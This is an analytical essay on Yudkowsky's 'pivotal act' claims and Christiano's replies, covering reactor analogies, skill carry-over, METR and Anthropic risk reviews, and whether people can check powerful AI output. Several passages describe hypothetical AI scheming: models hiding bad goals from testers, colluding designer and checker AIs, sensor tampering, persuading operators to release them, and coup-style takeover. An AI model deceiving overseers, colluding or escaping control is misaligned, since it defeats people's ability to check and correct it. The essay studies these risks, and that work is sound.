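If P is above D, a developer can't keep its system safe by keeping it weak. The design has to make it safe, which is why Yudkowsky compares such a system to a nuclear core.

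When a uranium atom splits in a reactor, it releases neutrons, and some of these split other atoms. The multiplication factor is the average number of new splits that each split causes. The reaction dies away if this factor is below 1 and keeps growing until something stops it if the factor is above 1.

*The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, published on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, describes how Enrico Fermi's team first crossed that line on 2 December 1942, under the stands of a university sports ground in Chicago. Fermi had a control rod made of wood and cadmium pulled out another twelve inches, and predicted that the radioactivity would now climb without levelling off. The factor reached 1.0006. The radioactivity doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, increasing about 16,000 times, before Fermi shut the pile down.

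If the pile's neutron multiplication factor had been about 0.65 percent above 1, the pile would have exploded. A small share of the neutrons in a reactor come out seconds late, and as long as the reaction depends on them to keep growing, it grows slowly enough for people to control. Above that threshold, the reaction grows without them, too fast for anyone to move a control rod in time.

A reactor therefore has no equivalent of a pivotal weak act. It is harmless without supervision only while the factor is below 1, and there it is also useless as a source of power. Once it can sustain a reaction, somebody has to supervise it. If Fermi's team had let the reaction keep growing all night, the graphite could have caught fire or the uranium could have melted. Between 1 and 1.0065 the reactor is useful, but only people who understand it can control it. Yudkowsky expects the builders of a pivotal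 AGI to be in roughly that position, but without an accurate theory like Fermi's.

Yudkowsky and Soares think this theory made the pile safe, since the pile had almost none of the inspectors, rulebooks and concrete walls that people associate with nuclear safety. They also admit Fermi could have been wrong. In 1954 the Castle Bravo bomb exploded with three times the expected force because its designers thought one of the two kinds of lithium in the fuel would do nothing. Those designers understood their subject far better than anyone now understands the inside of a large AI model.

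The comparison explains what would follow if P were above D, but it gives no evidence that P is above D. In a reactor, usefulness and danger begin at the same point because both depend on a single number. Nobody has found such a number for AI, and the many kinds of AI ability don't have to rise together.

The comparison also leaves out a middle option, a powerful AI system that would become weaker or stop when something went wrong with it. Nuclear engineers call a reactor passively safe if it stays safe without power or human action, and such a reactor can be very powerful. Designing the core so that the reaction slows when the core overheats can provide part of this safety. Yudkowsky's narrower use of "passively safe" makes it easy to forget that an AI system's safety could also be built in and then need little upkeep. He thinks that developers don't know how to build it in, but that is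 a separate claim, which takes up much of Section B.

A LessWrong user who published a list of disagreements in September 2024 objected that AI systems are sturdier than reactor cores. If researchers remove part of a neural network, later parts often correct the resulting errors without retraining. This is reassuring about breakdowns, but a system with the wrong goals that keeps working after damage will also keep pursuing those goals.

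### Letting people do the dangerous thinking

Mowshowitz accepts point 9, but his qualification weakens point 7 more than his remarks about secrecy do. He agrees that whatever performs a pivotal act can't be safe through weakness, but he applies this to people and AI together. He says one could imagine putting all the unsafe thinking "into the humans". People are already capable of dangerous thoughts and plans, and he sees no particular reason they couldn't perform a pivotal act on their own.

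If people managed it without any AI, P would be below H. Point 7 would still technically hold, because this wouldn't be a pivotal weak act as Yudkowsky defines it, but point 6 would be false, because nobody would need an aligned AGI any more. It is more likely that people would do part of the work and an AI would do the rest. Suppose an act needs 100 units of ability, people can supply 80, and an AI becomes dangerous at 50. An AI working alone would need twice the dangerous level, but one that only made up the difference would need 20 units and could be quite harmless. The numbers are invented, and abilities don't really add up like this, but point 7 is phrased as if the AI must supply all the ability.

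Yudkowsky's best reply is that the last 20 units are the hard ones. If people can't work out the decisive step, the AI has to do the part they understand least, and adding people to the rest of the job doesn't make that part easier or safer. This reply seems right for an act that depends on one brilliant invention but wrong for one that depends on a lot of ordinary work.

The ability can also be spread over many institutions. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* quotes the first half of point 7 and calls it correct and important, but draws nearly the opposite lesson from it. It argues that if no single actor can do something pivotal with a safe AI, then no single actor should try, and many states and companies should each do a part. Its example is an "AI immune system" that various countries would build and install separately, made up of a much more secure internet and a network of devices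 that can disable any computers running rogue AI.

Yudkowsky answered in the comments by asking what "way more secure" meant, who would run the devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. He wrote that he had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank that these things are scary, and that a vague plan sounds less scary only because it is vague. Placing the immune system on the scale would require answers to the same questions. Detecting a rogue AI on any computer in the world might take an ordinary monitoring program, or it might take a system smart enough to outwit the rogue AI, which its own makers would also have to worry about.

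## Proposed weak acts, and whether useful ability comes before dangerous ability

A single good example would refute point 7, and people have proposed several candidates. In *On AGI Ruin*, Mowshowitz words the claim more cautiously than Yudkowsky does, saying that all the *known* pivotal acts require a powerful AGI. To count as a counterexample, a proposed act must stop every other AGI builder and require AI, and that AI must be harmless.

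### A machine that only proves theorems

One candidate predates the list by about seven weeks. In *Pivotal acts from Math AIs*, the LessWrong user azsantosk (2022) discussed remarks Yudkowsky had made in his debate with the AI researcher Richard Ngo. Yudkowsky had said he would be "extremely interested" in any way to save the world with an AI that only proved theorems. He imagined aliens who promise to hand over an aligned superintelligence in exchange for a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers. In that case, he would try to build a shallow system that learned an enormous number of simple proof patterns through self-play and searched through them very deeply, without grasping mathematics as abstractly as people do. He wasn't sure this would work, but he thought it was possible under his model of intelligence.

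Yudkowsky accepted that an AI might beat every person at something very hard without pursuing goals in the wider world, though he didn't know how to build one without killing everybody. One of his worries was that people prove theorems with abilities they also use to make tools and deal with one another, so a system that proved theorems as people do might acquire those abilities too. The larger problem was that there are no such aliens, and nobody knows a theorem whose proof would save the world.

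azsantosk tries to fill that gap with what the post cheerfully calls a stupid plan, in the hope that readers will improve it. The AI's owners use its proofs to earn $100 billion or more in fields such as finance and materials science. They spend the money on an international intelligence agency that looks for dangerous AGI research. Then they persuade the researchers to stop and win support for an international ban.

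This plan relies on the ban to stop every other builder, and azsantosk admits to having thought about the ban much less than the rest. A theorem prover wouldn't make governments agree to it. The ban would also have to limit computing power, because azsantosk expects that without that limit, lone geniuses will one day do dangerous research in their garages.

It isn't clear that the plan needs AI either. A commenter pointed out that it is two plans, one to make a lot of money and one to save the world with it, and that a very rich backer or a government was a more likely source of the money. azsantosk agreed and added that such a backer could start immediately. The post puts the yearly budgets of the NSA and the CIA at $10 billion and $15 billion, so $100 billion would run an intelligence agency as big as both combined for four years. If money is all the plan lacks, it counts against point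 6 but not against point 7.

azsantosk does give the AI one job that money might not buy, which is breaking widely used encryption and finding security holes that nobody else knows about. That makes the AI more necessary but less harmless, since breaking into computers is one of Yudkowsky's routes to catastrophe. And the shallow specialist he had in mind isn't what companies have built since. The systems they now train to do mathematics are general language models such as Claude, which also write software and talk to people.

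### Acts that are too crude or too selective

In *Is this a pivotal weak act?*, another LessWrong user, doomyeser (2024), asked whether spreading bacteria that decompose metal would qualify, since they would destroy the world's GPUs and much else. doomyeser wasn't advocating this and expected it to kill many people. Commenters answered that it isn't feasible and that it would amount to collapsing industrial civilization, and doomyeser largely accepted both points.

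The proposal wouldn't refute point 7 even if it worked, because doomyeser and Yudkowsky mean different things by "weak". doomyeser means an act that doesn't risk killing everyone, whether or not it involves AI, while Yudkowsky means that the AI is weak. One commenter supposed that Yudkowsky's definition also rules out the collapse of civilization, which even the low bar for success in his preamble would exclude.

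doomyeser does notice something that matters for Yudkowsky's estimate of the power required. Burning only GPUs is much harder than burning GPUs along with everything around them. Some of the ability needed for a pivotal act therefore goes into leaving hospitals and power stations alone, and nobody who wants to save people can do without that part.

doomyeser also mentioned a humane alternative, buying up most of the world's GPUs, but doubted that people worried about AI had enough money. Another user thought it would backfire anyway. Prices would rise only until manufacturers expanded, probably within five years, and would then fall lower than if nobody had bought the chips, because the factories would be producing on a larger scale.

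A different user asked, in *Is this a weak pivotal act*, about nanobots that eat evil AGIs and nothing else. The user expected rival companies to welcome them, since a company could build any AI it liked and the nanobots would destroy an evil one before it killed anybody. If they worked, they would stop every lethal system, and designing them would certainly take AI. But that AI would have to do most of what a GPU burner does and give the nanobots a way to tell an evil AGI from a good one, which alignment researchers can't do reliably themselves. The user suspected a problem like this and listed, as one possible objection, that even an aligned superintelligence might not make that distinction accurately. Even if the nanobots were harmless to people, the AI that designed them would not be passively safe.

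### An expert in nanotechnology and nothing else

Commenters under Mowshowitz's post discussed a more serious candidate, using an AI to design working nanotechnology. One expected that an AI able to do this would also be far better than people at hacking. The commenter also expected it to understand attacks such as Rowhammer, in which a program corrupts a computer's memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring memory cells, and to be able to model its operators and form deep strategies for dealing with them.

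Another commenter replied that this assumes the AI learns all these things at the same time. That commenter hoped to build an AI that was superhuman at nanotechnology but at or below human level at nearly every other dangerous task, and thought nanotechnology alone might be enough for a pivotal act. The first commenter agreed that this was worth hoping for, but said the builders would probably have to watch the AI's internal state and shape what it learned, and that just locking up a system they didn't understand would be nowhere near safe enough.

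Such a specialist could design the machines, but people would have to decide what the machines should do and how to deal with the governments that objected. One LessWrong commenter argued that people need an outline of the whole pivotal act before they can perform it with a narrow superintelligence, because they have to work out the details themselves. This is a problem for a developer who turned to AI because they had no plan.

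Being ordinary at everything except nanotechnology might not make an AI harmless either. It closes off some routes to catastrophe, but not the most direct one, in which people build a dangerous design the AI gives them. One of the dangerous systems in Yudkowsky's point 3 is smart enough to build nanotechnology and has permission to do so. It doesn't need to hack anything or persuade anybody, because people are already waiting to build what it designs. An AI with little grasp of people might have no reason to sabotage a design, but a simple mistake in a self-replicating machine could be just as bad.

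| Proposal | Stops every other builder? | Needs AI? | Is the AI harmless? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem prover that pays for an agency and a ban | Only if the ban works | Probably not | Perhaps, unless it also looks for security holes |
| Metal-decomposing bacteria | No, not feasible | No | No AI required |
| Buying up GPUs | No, factories make more | No | No AI required |
| Nanobots that eat only evil AGIs | Yes, if they can recognize one | Yes | No |
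| Expert in nanotechnology only | Only if people supply the plan | Yes | Disputed |

### Point 8 and the order in which abilities arrive

Yudkowsky doubts that anyone can build such a specialist because he thinks skills carry over (point 8). Training searches for procedures that solve the problems developers set, and he thinks the best procedures, which are also the easiest to find, are general. An AI that is good at figuring out how an unfamiliar system works can apply that skill to molecules, and also to the network its operators keep it on.

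Some carry-over between skills is almost certain, so the dispute is about how much. Suppose an AI needs 40 more points of engineering ability to perform a pivotal act and 20 more points of hacking ability to become dangerous. If every 10 points of engineering bring 8 of hacking, the AI becomes dangerous after gaining 25 points of engineering, before it can perform the act. If they bring only 2, it has gained 8 points of hacking by the time it can perform the act, so a pivotal weak act exists. The break-even rate in this example is 5 points of hacking per 10 of engineering.

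In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano thinks useful ability could well come first. His 25th disagreement is with Yudkowsky's view, as he reads it, that any AI capable of a pivotal act will also manipulate people so well that there is no point in having AIs debate each other as a check. Christiano replies that an AI with a human-like mix of abilities would surpass people at research and at persuasion around the same time, and either could come first. He adds that developers can influence the order. If they want a researcher, they will train the AI mainly on research, give it research tools and have many AIs collaborate, whereas an AI trying to win a debate by manipulation often works alone. He also expects, very weakly, that AIs have a natural advantage in research, because research is so unlike anything people evolved to do.

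Commenters under Mowshowitz's post had a similar argument about evolution. One thought that an AI improving evenly at everything would beat people at mathematics long before it beat them at deception, because people have spent a hundred thousand years evolving to resist manipulation. Another doubted this because so many people fall for crude deception every day. The first replied that people would be even easier to fool without that evolution, which may be true but doesn't show that they are hard to fool now.

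Christiano's points about training are more convincing, but they apply to developers who want a research specialist. Companies mostly sell conversational assistants and train them partly on people's ratings of their answers, which can reward persuasive answers as well as correct ones. Research ability can also be dangerous even if it comes before persuasion. An AI that is superhuman at research in general is presumably superhuman at AI research, and Yudkowsky counts a system as dangerous if it can make itself more dangerous.

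But an AI may not need superhuman understanding to be useful. Christiano writes in his 22nd disagreement that AI systems have huge advantages in speed and cost, and he expects them to transform the world well before they need to understand most of it better than people do. He originally added that they would make human contributions to alignment obsolete by then, but withdrew this after a commenter questioned it. The rest of his point still matters if people lack labour rather than ideas.

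### What training on one skill does for the others

lc's April 2026 review tested point 8 against four years of experience. Companies now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets a reward when it does well. According to lc, they spend billions of dollars on practice tasks for particular fields, and when they spend more on one skill, the model improves at that skill much faster than at anything else. lc concludes that point 8 "just turned out to be wrong" in the sense that matters. Companies could therefore train models for useful safety work, such as reviewing records of what other models did and catching them when they cheat, without also teaching them to take over the world.

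lc defended this in the comments with a question about money. If skills spread so readily, why don't companies train mostly on mathematics, where practice problems are cheap to make, and wait for their models to get better at law and software as well?

Oliver Habryka, who leads the team that runs LessWrong, thought that a company that tried this would stop making progress even in mathematics, because a model needs variety to keep improving at anything and would otherwise fit its practice problems too closely. He also thought lc had misread point 8. People can build a program that is good only at chess, but he read the point as a claim that any AI that does enough useful work to matter, for instance by performing a pivotal act or doing alignment research, will also be good at things nobody wants it to be good at. In his view, specialized training can push a model only slightly beyond the frontier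 in one field, and the main way to go further is to build a better model, which will be better at nearly everything. For example, he wrote that models trained to be good software engineers also become good lawyers.

Another commenter leaned towards lc's view, having come to expect slower progress after OpenAI released o1 and o3, its first reasoning models, because the gains from reinforcement learning seemed to spread so little to other skills. But the commenter also said the question was hard to settle without numbers. lc was sure that the companies had measured how much training on software improves other skills. Nobody in the discussion had that figure, which is needed to judge the engineering and hacking example.

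lc and Habryka could both be right, since Habryka distinguishes differences within one generation of models from progress between generations. Suppose each new generation raises every skill by 20 points, and special training raises one chosen skill by another 10. lc is describing the extra 10 points and Habryka the 20. Developers could then keep a useful skill somewhat ahead of a dangerous one, but the dangerous one would still rise with every generation. The useful skill would have to reach the level of a pivotal act while the dangerous one was still low, which might leave very little time.

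The extra 10 points may also go to the wrong skills. Models improve most at tasks whose results are easy to check. Habryka thinks this mostly hurts, because the alignment research that matters is hard to check, while skill at easily checked tasks may be enough for AI to start improving itself. One commenter disagreed, citing strong published results in automated safety research. The reply was that these weren't the kind of work needed to align a superintelligence.

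lc's own experience with computer security fits point 8 better than lc's verdict does. lc writes that current models are much better at security research than lc is, and that they help lc to patch applications. Finding a hole in a program takes many of the same skills as writing one, so companies that train models to write software are probably also making them better hackers, whether they want to or not. The carry-over from software to manipulating people is presumably much smaller. Point 8 therefore looks right about some pairs of skills and wrong about others, and it causes most trouble for a plan like azsantosk's, in which the useful job is itself breaking codes and finding security holes.

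### Safety through weakness

For now, the best argument that leading models won't cause a catastrophe is that they can't. In August 2026 Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026), an assessment of its models that covers February to July. The report's first claim about misalignment is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which roughly means the ability to do serious harm unnoticed. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post interpreting the document for security specialists, reports that the company rated the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as "low", up from "very low" in its previous report.

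Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this for METR, an organization that tests what AI models can do. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

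Yudkowsky would call such models passively safe. If METR is right, there was a period in 2026 when AI could do a lot of useful work but couldn't cause a catastrophe. Such a period is consistent with point 7, which is only the claim that nobody can use an AI this weak to end the danger, and so far nobody has done so.

This kind of safety disappears as models improve, and developers may not be able to tell exactly when. In June, before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model had solved in METR's tests. The tasks were no longer hard enough for METR to put an upper limit on the model's abilities, so it relied partly on past trends and on what Anthropic had told it when it judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

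METR published two more assessments on 5 November. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, so a safety margin that would have lasted two years at the earlier rate would now last about one.

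The danger needn't grow in step with ability. A commenter under lc's post compared it to a line that stays flat at zero and then turns upwards. If a model is 50 units short of the bend and gains one unit a month, each new version looks as harmless as the last for about four years, and then the risk climbs even though progress hasn't sped up. The limitations Anthropic lists include a similar possibility, that relevant capabilities change suddenly with scale.

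Another commenter pointed out that the rest of the evidence also depends on the model being weak. Anthropic's checks for bad goals work partly because the model isn't yet capable enough to hide them. If a weak model shows no sign of bad goals, that is decent evidence that it has none. But a model strong enough to deceive its testers might show no sign of bad goals even if it had them, and by then it might also be strong enough to do serious harm.

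## Whether people could check a decisive output before using it

A developer who can't tell whether a strong model has good goals might still get safe output from it. The model could run on isolated machines and output only a document, such as a plan or a design. People would study the document and act on it only if they found nothing wrong, so they would have to trust their own reading but not the model.

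In point 30, Yudkowsky rejects the idea that people could check a decisive output before using it, calling this another form of the pivotal weak act that doesn't exist. He argues that if people can't end the danger today, a plan that ends it must use something the AI has discovered and they don't know, at the very least that a certain series of actions leads to the world they want. He concludes that people won't be able to work out all the results of those actions from their own knowledge. If they could, the AI would have to be "much weaker than humans in that domain". He adds that nobody could guarantee they had foreseen every effect of a plan made by a hostile person as clever as themselves who was trying to fool them.

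But people can often check an answer they couldn't have found. Hardly anyone can say offhand which two whole numbers above 1 multiply to give 8,051, but anyone who is told "83 and 97" can confirm it in a minute, even if a liar told them. So even if people don't know a plan in advance, they may still be able to check it.

Yudkowsky's claim is stronger than this example suggests because he requires a check of *all* the results. Multiplying 83 by 97 confirms the only thing anybody wanted to know about the answer. To check a plan to stop AI development everywhere, people would have to confirm both that it would work and that it would have no terrible side effects. Yudkowsky notes in point 29 that an AI's output takes effect through the real world, which people only partly understand. In his example in point 36, someone in the thirteenth century could study a correct design for an air conditioner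 and still not see why the air comes out cold, because the machine uses physical laws that nobody knew then.

But that person could build the machine and feel the air. Testing can substitute for understanding if a small trial is possible and people can survive a bad result. A developer could try a GPU-destroying machine on one processor in a sealed room. That would show that the machine destroys processors, but not what billions of copies would do outside.

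### How much easier checking is

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (disagreement 19), Christiano calls the claim that people couldn't check a decisive output "probably wrong and clearly overconfident". He says that checking work is much easier than producing it in virtually every field of practical research and development.

A reader asked for five or ten examples, from different fields, of work that is easier to check than to produce. The person who answered most fully began with computer science, where a mediocre researcher can recognize an important new idea without being able to come up with one. They also listed software, computer chips, theories in physics (confirming that general relativity fits the evidence is far easier than inventing it), philosophy and alignment research, but conceded that the evidence in the last two is less objective. They added that software is easier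 to check if the checker can run it, and if its author also explains it clearly and writes good tests.

Another commenter disagreed about most kinds of expertise, arguing that much of the difficulty lies in knowing which questions to ask. Someone who can't hack can see whether a break-in worked, but may not think to ask whether another person could understand or modify the code. The commenter added that few programmers prove their programs correct, because stating exactly what a program should do is usually about as hard as writing it.

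Checkers can also be confident and wrong. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that any map can be coloured with four colours so that no neighbouring countries share one. Mathematicians accepted it for eleven years, until one found the flaw. Kempe made an honest mistake, and several commenters thought that checking becomes much harder, perhaps harder than doing the work oneself, when the author is trying to deceive the checker.

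The person who had given the examples replied that someone trying as hard as possible to make hardware that people will judge useful will normally make useful hardware. Making something useless that passes careful inspection is possible, but apparently much harder. This argument is convincing for outputs that don't work, but an output that works and also does something else is worse. A chip with a backdoor for attackers can do every calculation correctly and pass every test of its usefulness.

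The same person added that recognizing a good argument against a piece of hardware is also easier than designing deceptive hardware. So a second AI could look for flaws, and people might only have to judge its objections.

Yudkowsky expects the two AIs to collude. In point 35 he imagines a designer that offers to share half the universe with any checker that lets its design through. Christiano answers in his 24th disagreement that such schemes needn't depend on what the AIs want. Developers can use training to search for an AI that raises compelling objections to other AIs' proposals. If they plant flaws in some designs, a checker that doesn't report them will score badly, and training will change it. This should produce a checker that is good at finding planted flaws, but it may still not report a real flaw if it can tell real flaws from planted ones, so the planted flaws would have to be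 very realistic.

Christiano doesn't think people can check everything. He says his own organization has described several difficulties, including an AI that tampers with sensors in ways so unfamiliar that people wouldn't recognize the tampering however long they studied its proposals, and a harmful action with no visible consequences for many years. He also says that his point about checking isn't part of his central hopes for alignment. He objects to Yudkowsky's certainty that no checkable output could be enough. That certainty does look unjustified, because Kempe's proof and the chip with a hidden way in show only that checking can fail.

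### Building large projects out of small tasks

Yudkowsky argues separately, in point 11, against relying on safe practice to get a decisive result. A company can let an AI play millions of games of Go because a lost game costs almost nothing, but it can't let an AI fail to build nanotechnology a million times. So the AI has to practise on cheaper tasks and then do a very different one. It can perform a pivotal act only if its abilities carry over that far, and its good behaviour then has to carry over just as far, to a situation in which nobody has tested it.

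Christiano replies in his 15th disagreement that people are unlikely to build this kind of system. He expects the first AIs that transform the world to be trained on small tasks with quick results. Large projects would then combine those abilities, with many people involved at first and more automation over time. To develop a new material, for instance, separate AIs might search the literature, propose compounds, write simulations and plan experiments. Each would do roughly what it was trained to do, and people could inspect the results at every stage.

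The commenter whose question led Christiano to withdraw part of his 22nd disagreement tentatively read point 11 differently. The commenter took Yudkowsky to mean that an AI trained on weak tasks either stays too weak to build nanotechnology or learns a "general core of intelligence", in which case, once people set it to work on nanotechnology, it will kill them.

Dividing the project into small tasks answers Christiano's version of point 11 better than it answers this one. Somebody has to decide which pieces to make and how they fit together. While people do this planning, no AI needs the general ability that Yudkowsky fears. As automation takes over the planning, the planning system needs something like that ability, and people again have to ask whether they can trust a system outside the conditions in which they trained it. Neither man's argument settles how much the project can achieve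 before then.

Inspecting every piece may not be enough either. If each of 1,000 parts has a one in a thousand chance of containing a serious flaw that the inspectors missed, the whole design has only about a 37 percent chance of containing no such flaws. One LessWrong commenter compared the problem to reviewing code. A reviewer who is unsure can reject the code or ask for an explanation, so the dangerous outputs are those the reviewer wrongly feels sure about. The commenter thought a good reviewer would rarely make this mistake, and that a system that tolerates errors could survive the few that got through. Error tolerance works well against accidental flaws, but a hostile designer would put the flaw where the system could least tolerate it.

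lc's 2026 review gives Christiano high marks for his 15th disagreement. Companies do now train models on enormous numbers of short tasks, and researchers have made their early advances by working closely with those models, not by asking one of them for nanotechnology in a single step. lc thinks this widens the range of safe pivotal acts, because people oversee the process and the real work is closer to the practice tasks than Yudkowsky expected. A commenter doubted that people would stay involved, given how companies race each other and how much more effective AI will be than their own researchers. The commenter also thought that lc had fairly ordinary scientific advances in mind, and that many short training runs wouldn't show whether anyone could trust an AGI to design and carry out a pivotal act.

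They also disagreed about point 30, which lc calls "straightforwardly wrong". lc's evidence is the security work described earlier. A model can quickly read an application's entire source code and test dozens of unusual cases, yet lc thinks almost all of its work would be understandable to lc if the model explained it. This is a good counterexample to Yudkowsky's remark that an AI whose actions people fully understand must be much weaker than people. The model is better than lc at the job, largely because it is fast and doesn't get tired.

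But lc says only that the model *could* explain everything if that were economic, so in practice lc must be taking a good deal on trust. The explanation would also come from the model, so relying on it means assuming the model is honest, and checking was supposed to make that assumption unnecessary.

The commenter was more sceptical of point 30 than of Yudkowsky's other points but thought lc had overlooked how complicated a pivotal act would be. People might in principle be able to understand a design for GPU-burning nanotechnology, but it could take months or years. They would have to be sure that the machines attacked only GPUs, and not people or the AGI's off switch. A political plan might work through odd chains of cause and effect that are even harder to follow.

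### A textbook from ten mathematicians

One commenter under *On AGI Ruin* proposed asking a language model for an alignment textbook from the future, which today's experts would then check. The model would be about as capable as ten copies of Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, working on the book for 20 years. The commenter thought that ten Taos would probably solve alignment in that time, but would find it much harder to alter the proofs so subtly that a team of experts built an unaligned AI.

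The experts could test the model in ways that nobody can test a human author. They could wipe its memory, ask for another textbook and compare the two, or give the same request to a different model. They could switch off parts of the network and see how the text changed. They could also ask the model to write papers exposing malicious proofs in its own book. To deceive them, ten separate teams of Taos would have to hide the same flaw in all their books without communicating.

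Comparing books works well against random mistakes, but less well against mistakes that come from the model itself. Copies of one model have the same training, so they may all make the same mistakes. They may also be able to cheat without communicating, because if there is one obvious place to hide a flaw, each copy can choose it and predict that the others will too. Books from models built by different companies would be better evidence, although those models also learn from much of the same text.

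Another commenter objected that this misdescribes the work, since most of alignment isn't proving things that are hard to prove. Researchers also have to work out how agents build other agents, and find a promising way to build one that helps people. The commenter argued that any solution has to work in a world full of agents and deception, so an AI that writes the textbook has to understand both. The commenter suspected that such an AI would already be dangerous, and thought it would find talking its operators into releasing it much easier than solving alignment.

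A further objection was that an aligned AI won't stay aligned if attackers can hack it, so a useful design also has to resist attack. The textbook's author would have to think like an attacker at a superhuman level to produce such a design. The commenter wrote that a textbook written without that skill would be "beautiful, logical, coherent, and insecure". But an author who had the skill would presumably also be superhumanly good at deception.

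The proposer replied that people could ask an aligned but insecure AI for a better textbook, provided it answered before anyone hacked it. This only helps if the experts have already confirmed that the first design is aligned, which was the hard part. The proposer's better reply was that skill at attacking software needn't bring skill at deceiving experts, since some security researchers are excellent at finding flaws in systems but poor at reading people. Even a superhuman deceiver would struggle against people who could reset and rerun it as often as they liked.

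The proposer was most hopeful about models that don't descend from reinforcement learning, which rules out today's leading models.

### Proofs, experiments and alignment research

Mathematics now has clear cases of an AI producing something very hard that people can safely accept. In an early case, in July 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Only five contestants had solved the hardest of the three. AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them.

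In a check of this kind, a program confirms that every step follows from the earlier ones by fixed rules. It would have rejected Kempe's proof at the faulty step. Mathematicians only have to make sure that the theorem and its definitions mean what they intended, without having to trust the AI or even follow its ideas. People can therefore check some output from a powerful AI that they couldn't easily produce themselves, although proving theorems doesn't by itself stop anyone from building a lethal AI.

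In other sciences, such as chemistry and biology, researchers usually have to run an experiment to find out whether an idea is right, and an AI that produces ideas faster doesn't speed up the experiment. As the earlier stages of research get easier, testing can become the bottleneck.

This is consistent with Christiano's view, because checking can be much easier than producing and still limit the pace of work. For example, a laboratory that needs ten hours to develop an idea and one hour to test it gets through four ideas in a 44-hour week. If AI cuts the ten hours to six minutes, the laboratory gets through 40 ideas and spends 40 of its 44 hours testing. Even if developing ideas took no time, it could get through only 44 a week, eleven times its original rate, unless AI also sped up the tests.

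Some alignment research is easier to check than the rest. If a researcher claims that a monitoring method catches models that cheat, others can run the method on models that are known to cheat and count how many it catches. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano expects people to learn a lot from experiments like this. Parts of the theory could be formal proofs, which a computer can check. But a proof that a system is safe depends on its definition of "safe", and a computer can't tell whether that definition leaves out something people care about.

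The most important claim is that a given method will produce a superintelligence that doesn't kill everyone. Nobody has a good enough definition to prove this, and nobody can safely test it by building the superintelligence and waiting. Christiano accepts that companies will probably be able to build valuable products without solving alignment, so commercial success won't show whether they have solved it. People would have to rely on experts to judge arguments and experiments on weaker systems, and the objections about expertise and deception apply most strongly to that kind of checking.

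Checking a design also takes time, which a developer only a few months ahead of its rivals may not have. The developer could start checking sooner by having weaker models produce the design before anyone can build a lethal system. Experts would then have longer to study the design and less reason to fear that the model that produced it was capable enough to fool them.

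## Christiano's alternative: many contributions, none of them decisive

Weaker models could do more than draft a design for experts to check. Christiano thinks that many modest uses of aligned AI could together make a catastrophe much less likely, though none would end the danger alone. He says so in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, which he wrote partly in response to the list and, by his own account, in the same rambling style. It lists 19 agreements and 27 disagreements and closes with some remarks on how Yudkowsky argues.

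Christiano admits that he mostly doesn't argue for his disagreements, which is a little awkward because he also complains that Yudkowsky's confident assertions go far beyond his arguments. But Christiano needs less argument than Yudkowsky, since a critic only has to make one way of surviving plausible. Still, readers who want his reasons for a positive claim, such as the one about pivotal acts, often have to look in the comments or work them out themselves.

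Kosoy's 2023 review traces the main disagreements to three questions: how fast AI will take off, how promising current alignment methods are, and what kinds of argument people should listen to. Of these, the speed of takeoff matters most for the pivotal-act claims.

### What the two men agree on

Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky on several points that most people would find alarming. He thinks there is a good chance that powerful AI systems will deliberately and permanently take power from humanity. This may well happen as an abrupt coup with little opportunity to resist, and he thinks people keep replacing that possibility with duller stories that suit their own views. He also doesn't expect robot armies to give much warning, because he estimates that less than a year will pass between AI only doing research and AI controlling everything, with killer robots everywhere.

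Once AI has a large impact on the world, Christiano expects the world to become unrecognizable within years rather than decades, and he sees "a real chance that it's months". He also says that not building powerful AI is a difficult policy problem, because it requires a kind of cooperation between countries that has often failed even when the stakes were obvious and the temptation to cheat was much smaller.

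Christiano accepts much of the danger behind points 4 and 5. He thinks systems that could end human control may come soon, and that an agreement not to build them would be hard to reach. He disagrees with point 6, where Yudkowsky concludes that somebody must therefore perform one very large act.

### How ordinary uses of AI could shrink the danger

In his fifth disagreement, Christiano writes that the idea of an AI-enabled pivotal act "seems misguided". He thinks aligned AI can shorten the period of risk by advancing alignment research, by convincingly demonstrating the danger of unaligned AI, and by using up free energy before an unaligned AI can exploit it. In his view, these contributions can greatly reduce the risk even if none of them is decisive. He also thinks that looking for a single decisive act gives people an unrealistic picture of the future and of what AI companies should do.

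Alignment research would advance in a cycle. Researchers at a company start with a model that can help them but can't overpower anyone. They use it to suggest ideas, find problems with them and propose changes. They train the next model with the best of these ideas, which makes it a better assistant and, if the ideas worked, a safer one. Once they have a reliable method, other developers can adopt it, and fewer will build a lethal system by accident. But a good method doesn't help with a developer that ignores it, so it would have to be cheap enough that even a company whose leaders disdain talk of AI safety had no reason to refuse it.

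Demonstrations are meant to persuade people who don't yet believe in the danger. Researchers might show that a model behaves well when it detects a test and badly when it doesn't, and let legislators or rival companies repeat the experiment. Christiano argues in his 16th disagreement that researchers can study this sort of deception before it becomes lethal. Anyone convinced by the result might slow AI development, spend more on safety or support regulation.

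This part of his alternative is in tension with two points on which he agrees with Yudkowsky. He thinks there probably won't be a strong consensus about the risk until AI poses a meaningful existential risk every year, and that even with a consensus the world might respond in a totally unproductive way. For this part to work, AI-assisted demonstrations would have to change minds far more effectively than he expects the evidence alone to.

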